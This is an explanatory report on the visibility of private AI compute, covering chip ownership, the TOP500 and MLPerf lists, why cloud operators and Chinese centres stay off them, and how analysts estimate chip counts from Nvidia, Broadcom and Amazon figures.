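# How visible private AI training compute is to governments and the public

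## AI computing power: who owns it and what outsiders can know about it

AI compute is the capacity of chips specialized for training and running AI models. Five private companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. These companies largely decide for themselves how much to publish about their machines. Outsiders who want to know more have to piece it together from chip sales, company accounts, building permits, satellite photographs and electricity records.

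### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work an AI model requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for drawing images. Google designs its own, the TPU. Operators stack the chips in tall cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A cluster is a group of AI chips at one location, networked to work on one job. A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips and their cooling, power supply and backup generators, and it may hold several clusters.

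Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. During training, software runs a model on a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A big training run can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model is called inference, and the same chips can often do both. Answering one chatbot question takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in a training run, but a great many people ask questions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributed most AI compute to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training and experiments.

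### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure a training run by its total number of FLOPs. OpenAI's first GPT model took about 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) in 2018, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 in 2026. Parekh (2026) cites both figures from the *New York Times* in *AI*.

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. At that speed, a single H100 would take two and a half hours to do the calculations for training the first GPT and about 16,000 years for GPT-6 Astra.

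Chips differ in speed, so counting them is a poor measure of computing power. An H100-equivalent is the AI compute of one H100, measured by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI rates Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 times as fast, so 1,000 of them equal about 2,300 H100-equivalents. The unit suits training better than inference, where memory and the links between chips matter a lot. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that a new chip can improve inference by much more than its raw speed suggests.

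IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment alone draws. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to include the chip's share of the surrounding processors, switches and storage, which gives about 1.27 kilowatts per chip. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, so a site that draws 12 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of computers has a PUE of 1.2. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, a low value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A figure in megawatts is therefore ambiguous unless it is labeled as IT or facility power. For example, the 96 sites in a count by Epoch AI have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power.

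### From government laboratories to companies

In 2019 the leading AI machines were in government laboratories. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and academic partners, used company announcements, news and existing lists to compile a dataset of 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system needed AI chips on one campus and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies' share of the recorded performance rose from just under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent.

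The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the AI compute that fits the definition, and coverage varies by company. It includes about half of Meta's compute and none of Apple's. Such low coverage makes any percentage drawn from the dataset uncertain, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the missing compute is probably mostly private, and the true company share in 2025 was more likely above 80 percent than below it.

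Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. In March 2025, the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis.

| | Summit (2019) | Colossus (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.46 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^20 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | about $200 million | about $7 billion |

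Both columns are now out of date. By November 2026, the largest AI data center was Colossus 2, a newer facility of the same group, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates for the Memphis campus of 670,000 chips, 1.29 gigawatts of IT power and a cost of $48.7 billion. The cost includes land and buildings, so it is not directly comparable with the $7 billion in the table. It also adds little independent evidence, because Epoch AI's standard method is to multiply a site's IT power by a fixed cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt.

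Most of the shift is due to money. Government machines were built for scientific research, and the two most expensive, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. Once AI models became commercial products, companies could justify spending ten times as much on one system and building dozens of them. Public laboratories usually announce what they buy, but companies don't have to. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure inside their own borders.

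### Owner and user

The company that owns a cluster of AI chips is often not the one that decides what runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they depend on. They rent the rest from cloud operators, companies that own data centers and sell computing time. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only some of them because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them to run its other products.

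SpaceX had acquired xAI, and in May 2026 a competitor, Anthropic, announced that it would use all of the compute at the original Colossus site in Memphis, by then called Colossus 1 (more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs). SpaceX had already moved its own AI training to Colossus 2, according to a post by Musk quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 partly because it had run into delays and mismatched chips while trying to link the site to its other data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

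Someone watching the data center from outside would have seen very little of this. The building, the owner and the chips stayed the same while the user changed. The work apparently changed too, to inference, since Anthropic said the new capacity would serve its paying subscribers. The public knows about the switch because the two companies chose to announce it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. The price, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, became public only when SpaceX filed a prospectus to sell shares, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*.

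### Five questions about one cluster

How visible AI compute is depends on what an outsider wants to know about it: whether it exists, who owns it, where it is, who uses it, or what it runs. An outsider may be able to answer one of these questions well without being able to answer another.

In a hypothetical case, a small cloud operator called Larkfield buys 50,000 H100 chips and installs them in a rented building outside a town in Ohio. An AI developer leases the whole cluster for a year, and neither company issues a press release.

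The chips' existence is the easiest thing to establish, at least in bulk. Nvidia reports its revenue, and analysts use it to estimate how many chips were sold. That total includes Larkfield's 50,000 chips but doesn't identify them as Larkfield's.

Ownership is harder to determine. A building permit may name the site's developer but not the company that holds the chips. Outside investors may also own part of the hardware through a joint venture, as Epoch AI notes they do at some of xAI's data centers.

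Larkfield is hard to hide from anyone who looks in the right place, because its cooling equipment stands outdoors. An analyst can use photographs of that equipment to estimate the site's IT power, about 64 megawatts, and from that the number of chips. Epoch AI expects such power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. For Larkfield, that means a range of roughly 36,000 to 70,000 chips, if the analyst has guessed the chip model correctly. But an analyst has to find the site first, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts.

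The tenant's name is in a private contract. Epoch AI, which studies data centers full-time, describes their rental arrangements as "often secret".

A photograph of the roof cannot show whether the cluster is training a model or answering questions for an existing chatbot. If it trained a model at 40 percent of its peak speed, the rate that Pilz and colleagues assume for large runs, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

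### What the public, a regulator and an intelligence agency can each obtain

With patience, the public can learn a lot about AI computing power from announcements, financial filings, permits and commercial satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centers covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

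A regulator can compel answers if a law gives it the power. It could ask Nvidia for its sales records, Larkfield for a declaration and a copy of the lease, and the tenant for an account of its training runs, then compare them. If the records showed a sale of 50,000 chips and Larkfield declared 40,000, the regulator would know where to send an inspector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies on this kind of check, comparing complete chip records with declared clusters and inspecting suspect sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses three main reporting schemes. An international chip registry would cover which chips exist and who owns them, reports from cloud operators and developers would cover their use, and only workload monitoring would cover what the chips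 run. The paper's many contributors disagree about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

A regulator's authority normally stops at the border, but an intelligence agency can collect information abroad without anyone's consent. It can use better satellites than the public can buy, intercept messages or recruit an employee. In principle, these methods could reveal even the tenant's name and the workload. However, the information they produce is patchy, and the agency will rarely publish it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use compulsory reports for compute at home and intelligence for compute abroad.

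### Reasons to look and reasons for secrecy

Enforcing safety rules is one reason to want these answers. Some laws and proposals set requirements for models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, and nobody can enforce these thresholds without knowing who trained what. Enforcement may be getting harder anyway. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Larkfield's cluster could perform that much computation in a month. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that training on this scale could escape agreements that monitor only the largest clusters.

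The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but cannot judge whether the restrictions work without some idea of where chips end up. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify chip stockpiles at home and abroad now, before too many chips disperse among small buyers. Grid operators need to know how much power to plan for. Governments also compare their computing capacity with their rivals', and competition authorities are interested in how few companies hold a resource that every AI developer needs.

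Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. A competitor could infer a firm's plans from the size and timing of its clusters. Cloud customers expect the operator not to report what they do on its machines, and confidentiality may be a legal duty when the customer is a hospital or a bank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the strongest forms of monitoring provoke the strongest objections, and that better engineering alone cannot remove the conflict. The objections are stronger for some of the five questions than for others. For example, a log of workloads could reveal a great deal about customers, while a company's total number of chips reveals nothing about any of them.

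Companies could disclose some useful facts without reducing their customers' privacy. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks them to publish the amount of compute used to train each model, which they already know and could release immediately. A company may hesitate because competitors would learn something about how efficiently it trains its models.

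## Voluntary lists, and why cloud operators stay out of them

The simplest evidence about large computers comes from voluntary registries, which are public lists that include a machine only if its operator submits it. The best known is the TOP500, which has ranked the fastest computers submitted worldwide every June and November since 1993. Government laboratories and universities use it to show what they have built, but the companies that own most AI compute rarely take part.

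### How a machine enters the TOP500

An operator runs a test program called High Performance Linpack and submits the score on the TOP500 website. The program solves a very large set of linear equations. Solving N equations with N unknowns takes about ⅔N³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed. The test requires 64-bit precision, about 16 decimal digits, which is standard in scientific computing.

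For example, Microsoft's Eagle, a cluster of H100 chips in its Azure cloud, solved about 11.8 million equations in its run, according to the list's data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). That takes 1.09 × 10^21 operations. Eagle scored 561.2 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), so the run must have lasted about 32 minutes.

Each record in the file has fields for the owner, town, country, year of installation, processor, network, speed, power and number of cores. Operators can leave some of them empty, and Microsoft gives neither a town nor a power figure for Eagle. No field covers who rents a machine or what it runs. An entry can therefore answer at most the first three of the five questions: whether a machine exists, who owns it and roughly where it is.

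The entry requirement is low by AI industry standards. A cluster at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ranked 432nd in June 2026 with a score of 3.11 petaflop/s, and its core count implies that it has only 80 H100s. Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud operator with 50,000 H100s, would score about 1.9 exaflop/s (1,900 petaflop/s) if its chips performed as well as Eagle's, enough to rank second in the world.

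Few operators are submitting new machines to the TOP500 list. The November 2026 list has 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). The combined score of all 500 systems was 18.73 exaflop/s in June (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026) and rose about 4 percent to 19.57 exaflop/s in November, according to the Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

Demand for computing hardware was at a record high during the same months. The TOP500's organizers think that growth has moved to "AI factories", data centers built to run AI at scale, according to a Network World report that 翁 summarizes. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) likewise links the shortage of new entries to AI data centers taking up new hardware. Someone who relied on the TOP500 alone would wrongly conclude that almost no large computers were being built.

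### Which companies are on it

Eagle is the only machine in the top ten of the June 2026 TOP500 list that belongs to one of the five hyperscalers, which together hold 71 percent of AI compute. The full list contains ten more entries connected with these companies, most of them small or old.

| Owner | Entries, June 2026 | Combined score, petaflop/s | Share of list total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9 | 760 | 4.1% |
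| Amazon (machine rented by a customer) | 1 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Meta (listed as Facebook) | 1 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Smaller AI clouds | about 40 | about 1,900 | about 10% |

Even this table overstates how much the hyperscalers participate. Microsoft is the only one of the five that takes part in any serious way. Its Eagle system, installed in 2023, accounts for nearly three quarters of their combined score. Meta's entry runs on Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016. The Amazon entry belongs to Descartes Labs, a customer that rented ordinary processors without AI chips and is listed as the machine's site.

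Smaller companies that rent out AI chips contribute more than twice as much. They include Nebius in the Netherlands, Core42 in the United Arab Emirates, SoftBank in Japan, NHN Cloud in South Korea and Yotta in India. The count of 40 is approximate because many are telephone companies with a cloud business on the side. CoreWeave, one of the largest American companies of this kind, is missing.

Another 77 entries list labels such as "Software Company" and "Service Provider T" instead of the owners' names. Some of these owners could be hyperscalers, but all 77 machines use ordinary processors, so knowing the names would add nothing to the count of AI compute.

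The largest AI clusters are absent from the list. The 200,000 chips that xAI had at Colossus in March 2025 would have scored about 7.8 exaflop/s at Eagle's rate per chip, three and a half times the score of the current number one. A run on so many chips would probably be less efficient, but Colossus would still have led by a wide margin.

### The list's share of world AI compute

Eagle's entry can be used to convert Linpack scores into H100s. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* explains that the TOP500's "cores" include both the GPUs' processing blocks and the ordinary processors' cores. An H100 has 132 such blocks. Each of Eagle's servers holds eight H100s and two 48-core processors, which adds 12 ordinary cores per GPU, for a total of 144. Dividing Eagle's 2,073,600 cores by 144 gives exactly 14,400 H100s.

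Each of those chips therefore contributed about 39 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). At that rate, the June total of 18.73 exaflop/s equals about 480,000 H100s. The list would then account for 2 to 3 percent of a world stock of 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents.

The stock is probably now above that range. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, alongside ownership shares for the end of 2025, and says the AI compute added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the estimate also dates from the end of 2025 and the total has since grown at that rate, it reached about 33 million by November 2026. The November list, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, would be 1.5 percent of that.

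The TOP500 includes an even smaller share of the hyperscalers' AI compute, about 0.2 percent. Their 11 entries convert to about 20,000 H100s, while their total is over 10 million (71 percent of 15 million).

These conversions are rough because 64-bit speed is a poor guide to AI performance. AI models work well with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chip designers have focused mostly on those formats. For example, the core count of NHN Cloud's largest entry implies 4,096 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a newer model than the H100. Each contributed only 34 teraflop/s, less than an H100 in Eagle, but at 8-bit precision a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The conversion therefore counts NHN Cloud's cluster as 3,500 H100s, when at 8-bit precision it is equivalent to over 9,000.

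For scientific machines, the conversion overstates AI capacity instead. LineShine, the Chinese computer at the top of the list, uses only general-purpose processors, yet the conversion rates it as equivalent to 56,000 H100s. A second test, HPL-MxP, allows lower precision for most of the calculation. LineShine is 16 times as fast as SoftBank's CHIE-4, a cluster of about 4,100 B200s, on standard Linpack, but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, because CHIE-4 speeds up by a factor of 24.4 and LineShine by only 3.6.

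Of the 500 systems in June, 224 had no accelerator chips, so part of the 18.73 exaflop/s is not AI compute in any useful sense. The two errors partly cancel, but working out by how much would require converting the entries chip by chip. Even if the true share were twice the estimated 2 to 3 percent, the list would cover at most about 6 percent.

### MLPerf, a test built for AI

MLPerf Training avoids the precision problem. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets a quality target for each of several AI models, and submitters report how long their machines take to train the models to that target. Most submitters are companies that sell hardware or computing time. Nvidia takes part regularly, Google has entered its TPUs, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro submit systems they sell. CoreWeave, which is missing from the TOP500, took part in a run on 2,496 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 2025.

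The results reveal little about how much compute anyone owns. Submitters choose how many chips to use, and the purpose is to demonstrate speed, so an entry gives only a lower limit on the size of the machine behind it. One of the largest entries, from Nvidia in June 2024, used 11,616 H100s, about 5 percent of the number of GPUs at Colossus 1. The entries also can't be added up to get a total, because the same chips can appear in several entries and in successive rounds.

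### A catalogue built from announcements

Better coverage requires searching for clusters instead of waiting for submissions. The catalogue of GPU clusters behind Pilz and colleagues' figures on private ownership came from such a search. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes how the team searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", then used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names of machines from the articles. The team added candidates from the TOP500, MLPerf and GPU rental marketplaces. Researchers then looked up each candidate by hand to find its chips, owner, location and starting date.

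This information was often incomplete. When a source gave a cluster's power but not its chip type, the team sometimes estimated the cluster's speed from the efficiency of the chips it most likely used, and marked the entry as less certain. The version used for analysis leaves out weak rumors, likely duplicates and clusters that may be spread over several locations.

Epoch AI compared the compute in the catalogue with estimates of how much existed, separately by chip model, by company and for China. The catalogue covered 10 to 20 percent overall, but coverage varied widely between owners and between chips.

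| Group | Estimated coverage, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Amazon | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 12% |
| Google TPU | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for sale in China | about 2% |

The totals used for comparison are estimates, which is one reason to treat the percentages as rough. The high estimate for the H100 is nearly twice the low one, even though it was the most closely watched AI chip in the world. But the differences between the rows are too large to be explained by error alone, and they match how the companies use and discuss their chips. Meta has almost nothing on the TOP500, yet the catalogue captured a larger share of its compute than of any other company's in the table, because Meta talks about its clusters in public. Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, so there is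 no buyer to announce a purchase.

News and announcements thus raised coverage to several times that of the TOP500, but they also introduced a bias that users of the catalogue can easily miss. A company's rank by recorded compute depends partly on how much it publicizes. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because a company that stops issuing press releases looks like one that has stopped building. Epoch AI's newer database of data centers, which relies on satellite images and permits, depends less on the owners' cooperation and covers more.

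### Possible reasons for staying out

The most obvious explanation for the systems missing from the TOP500 is that its Linpack benchmark measures 64-bit performance, which is of little use to a company that trains models with 8-bit numbers. This may be the deciding reason for Google, because its TPUs are not designed for 64-bit arithmetic and would score badly. CoreWeave's choice of MLPerf over the TOP500 is also consistent with this explanation.

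Irrelevance cannot fully explain the cloud operators' absence, though. The HPL-MxP test rewards the kind of arithmetic that AI chips do well, yet its June 2026 top ten contains no American cloud operator. Microsoft, SoftBank and Nebius all found the 64-bit test worth running on Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers could also publish the number of chips in each cluster without running any benchmark.

The cost of taking a cluster out of service is a more practical objection. Anthropic pays about $1.7 million an hour to rent Colossus 1. At that price, a 32-minute run like Eagle's would cost under $1 million. LineShine's run solved a larger problem and must have taken about four and a half hours, which would cost nearly $8 million. Engineers also need time to tune the software and repeat failed attempts, and three days of this work would cost more than $120 million in lost rent.

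An operator can avoid most of this expense by testing the machine before customers move in. The Next Platform notes that some centers run Linpack while checking a new system, even though they don't submit the results. Operators may not need to test every cluster. Microsoft's four Pioneer clusters, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, have the same score to the hundredth of a petaflop/s, which suggests that Microsoft measured one and submitted the result for all four. Cost therefore does little to explain why so few new clusters are listed, though it may discourage companies from benchmarking busy ones.

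Physical security is a weak explanation for staying off the TOP500, because the list doesn't require an address. Microsoft left the town blank for Eagle, and the Italian energy company Eni did the same for both of its machines in the top ten. Operators have reason to worry about sabotage and espionage, which a published address could make easier, but a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is already difficult to hide from its neighbors.

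Customer confidentiality does little to explain the general pattern either, because an entry contains nothing about tenants or their work. Nebius and Core42 list large clusters even though their business is renting out computing time. Confidentiality is a stronger reason when an operator builds a whole cluster for one AI developer. If outsiders know about the arrangement, the cluster's size and starting date reveal something about the developer's plans. The contract may also forbid the operator to publish those details.

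Secrecy toward competitors fits the evidence better. A rival can learn from Eagle's entry the exact number of GPUs, the type of network and the efficiency of the whole system, which reached 66 percent of its theoretical peak. These figures help indicate how large a model an AI company can train and how soon. The hyperscalers' existing entries are consistent with this concern, because they describe machines that were old or modest by 2026. Microsoft has listed nothing larger than Eagle in the three years since building it.

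Oil companies also have commercial secrets, yet they submit their machines. Eni has the sixth and eighth fastest on the June list, and ExxonMobil, Saudi Aramco and Petrobras also have entries. Their computers help them search for oil and gas, so the size of a machine reveals little about what they have found. In the AI industry, compute is much more closely tied to the product, so the size of a machine reveals more.

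AI companies also publicize their computing capacity, which is hard to explain by secrecy. Anthropic's announcement about Colossus 1 gave the number of GPUs and the power capacity, which is more than Microsoft's entry for Eagle contains. Meta's high coverage in Epoch AI's catalogue is similar evidence. A company making its own announcement can pick the date, choose the most flattering number and leave out the rest, whereas a benchmark entry follows a standard form and is ranked against others. Companies seem to care more about controlling how their figures are released than about keeping any particular figure secret.

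The entries also show who gains from taking part. Microsoft's entries are named after the virtual machines that Azure customers can rent, such as NDv5, so each one also advertises Azure to scientific users. Nvidia has seven machines on the list, and the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise has four of its own. Lenovo built all 77 of the machines with anonymous corporate owners. Since the TOP500 publishes the number of systems by manufacturer, Lenovo probably had a stronger motive to submit them than the owners did. Smaller AI clouds need to persuade customers that they can run a large cluster, and several present themselves as national projects. One Canadian entry, for example, is named Sovereign AI Factory.

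A hyperscaler gets little of this benefit. People already believe that Google can build a large computer, and its customers don't choose it for its place in a ranking. Even modest worries about cost or competitors are therefore enough to keep it from taking part. Hyperscalers would probably stay out even if the organizers replaced Linpack with a better test.

Some AI compute would stay outside such a list even if every operator cooperated. Linpack measures one machine working on one problem, but inference can run on many separate groups of chips in different buildings, and an operator has no natural reason to treat them as one computer. In their comment about AI factories, the organizers argued that growth has shifted from machines built for the hardest single problems to machines that serve many jobs at once.

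### China's withdrawal and the return of LineShine

Chinese sites held 228 of the 500 places on the TOP500 list in November 2019. By June 2026 they had 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Most of those 30 belong to anonymous service providers and use ordinary Intel processors. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which are among China's main owners of AI compute, do not appear by name in any of the Chinese entries. The Next Platform reported in late 2025 that China's national laboratories were boycotting the list.

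Fear of American sanctions is the usual explanation for Chinese operators' absence from voluntary lists. Since 2015 the United States has restricted sales to several Chinese supercomputing centers, and American officials can learn from a public entry which site has which chips. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters in its catalogue and rounds their figures to one significant digit, partly because attention from American think tanks had reportedly made Chinese sources less open. It also hopes these measures will keep owners from deleting information that is still public.

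In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list for the first time, at number one. It scored 2.198 exaflop/s, about 21 percent more than the American El Capitan, and was the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes the machine's custom Chinese processors and proprietary network but gives no reason for its submission.

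If fear of sanctions explains why Chinese centers are absent, a center should be most willing to submit when further sanctions could do it little harm. LineShine fits that prediction. The US government had already put the Shenzhen center on its Entity List in 2021, which means American companies need a license to supply it. 翁 writes that the center built the machine without access to American GPUs. The LineShine entry therefore could not expose a forbidden purchase of Nvidia chips. It would not expose a foreign supplier either, because it lists the processor but not the factory that made it.

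Prestige is a simpler explanation for the same facts. A center that has built the world's fastest listed computer from domestic technology has good reason to publicize it, especially while the United States is trying to hold back Chinese computing. Prestige and low risk both favored submission, and we can't tell from one machine which mattered more. LineShine's entry is more open than Eagle's in one respect, since it gives the town and a power draw of 42.2 megawatts.

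TOP500 says that no other big Chinese system was reported for the November list, so LineShine did not start a general return of Chinese machines to the list. There were smaller Chinese entries, however. 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算*, which counts 28 new systems instead of 27, says they included one with a processor from Hygon and one with a GPU from MetaX, both Chinese companies. Chinese operators have thus recently submitted machines that advertise Chinese chips, but not clusters of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's catalogue includes only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market.

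One would expect this pattern if Chinese operators weigh the prestige of an entry against the attention it attracts, but it does not prove that they fear sanctions in particular. American hyperscalers face no such threat and still keep nearly all of their AI clusters off the same list, so commercial secrecy could also explain much of the silence of Chinese technology companies. The sanctions explanation is stronger for China's national laboratories, which have no customers to protect and once competed openly for first place.

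LineShine also shows that a very large machine can stay off the public record for at least half a year. Its entry gives 2025 as the year of installation, but the TOP500 first listed it in June 2026, when it was the fastest computer ever to enter the ranking. Its listing depended entirely on a decision in Shenzhen to submit it.

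## Counting chips from production, sales and export records

A company can keep its cluster off every public list, but it still has to get the chips, and very few companies make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates CoWoS, the packaging step that mounts a processor beside its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible.

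Most of these firms are publicly traded and report their revenue every quarter. There are far more buyers, many of them private, and their chips often pass through a server maker or distributor. Outsiders can therefore estimate the world total more accurately than they can estimate how many chips most owners have. If Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud operator, paid about $28,000 for each of its 50,000 H100s, it added $1.4 billion to Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia's published accounts would not show who paid.

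### Turning Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, doesn't regularly publish how many it sells. Epoch AI estimates the number for each generation of chips by dividing revenue by price.

The calculation starts with the revenue Nvidia reports as "compute", which excludes the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the one ending January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts between 1 and 5 percent for software and cloud services.

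It then splits the rest between chip generations, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the newer generation, in the quarter ending January 2025, and said it made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the next quarter. Prices come from news reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia.

A simplified version for the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) from February 2024 to January 2025 looks like this:

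| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute revenue | $102.3 billion |
| After subtracting 3% for software and cloud | $99 billion |
| Hopper's share, about 80% | $79 billion |
| Divided by an average price of $28,200 | 2.8 million chips |

Epoch AI's full model works quarter by quarter and gives about 2.7 million chips for calendar year 2024. The weakest input is the price per chip. Epoch AI considers anything from $25,000 to $32,000 plausible for 2024, which gives between 3.2 million chips at the low price and 2.5 million at the high one. Published prices vary partly because Nvidia sells both bare chips and complete servers, so some prices are for a chip alone and others are for its share of a server.

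To combine the uncertainties, the model repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and takes the median result as the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most of the model's 90 percent intervals is about twice the lower bound, and the figures for Nvidia are the most certain.

### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped through October, excluding China, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check the model.

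| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

Huang actually said 6 million Blackwells, but was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

The close match in the bottom row is partly luck, because the errors in the two generations nearly cancel. They cancel less well in computing power, since one Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s. In H100-equivalents, the model's estimate is about 7 percent below Nvidia's figures.

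The Hopper result is also weaker support than it appears. Epoch AI knew Huang's number when it set its price ranges, and raised them partly because of it. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to them. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean 5 million chips, and a count of 4.2 million requires a price of about $30,000. Huang may have rounded heavily, or part of the $126 billion may have paid for server parts and lesser chips.

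Blackwell is the better test of Epoch AI's model, which was off by 15 percent. Epoch AI suggests that it may have set the prices too high, missed sales of cheaper versions or credited too much revenue to Hopper. Analysts, journalists and Nvidia had published a great deal about Blackwell, so errors for less documented chips are probably larger.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google doesn't sell its TPUs as ordinary products, so there is no sales revenue from which to estimate how many exist. But it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that reports its revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the custom chip revenue to Google.

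Google and Broadcom don't disclose the price Google pays per chip. Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then applying Broadcom's likely profit margin. A chip that costs C to make and sells at a gross margin m has a price of C ÷ (1 − m). Google's TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make, so a 60 percent margin gives a price of about $12,500, close to the model's median of $12,000. Two outside reports have similar estimates of $12,000 and $13,000, but a third has $8,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips than at $12,000.

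Epoch AI had neither revenue figures nor a reliable price for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In early January 2026, it estimated the number of chips in two large data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic, guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips they held, and calculated a total of 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number. Because a Trainium2 has only about two thirds of an H100's speed, the excess came to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the world total.

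The figures for Huawei come from other analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000, equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. It thinks the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, without TSMC parts or foreign memory. The department's figure is hard to use because nobody has published what it includes.

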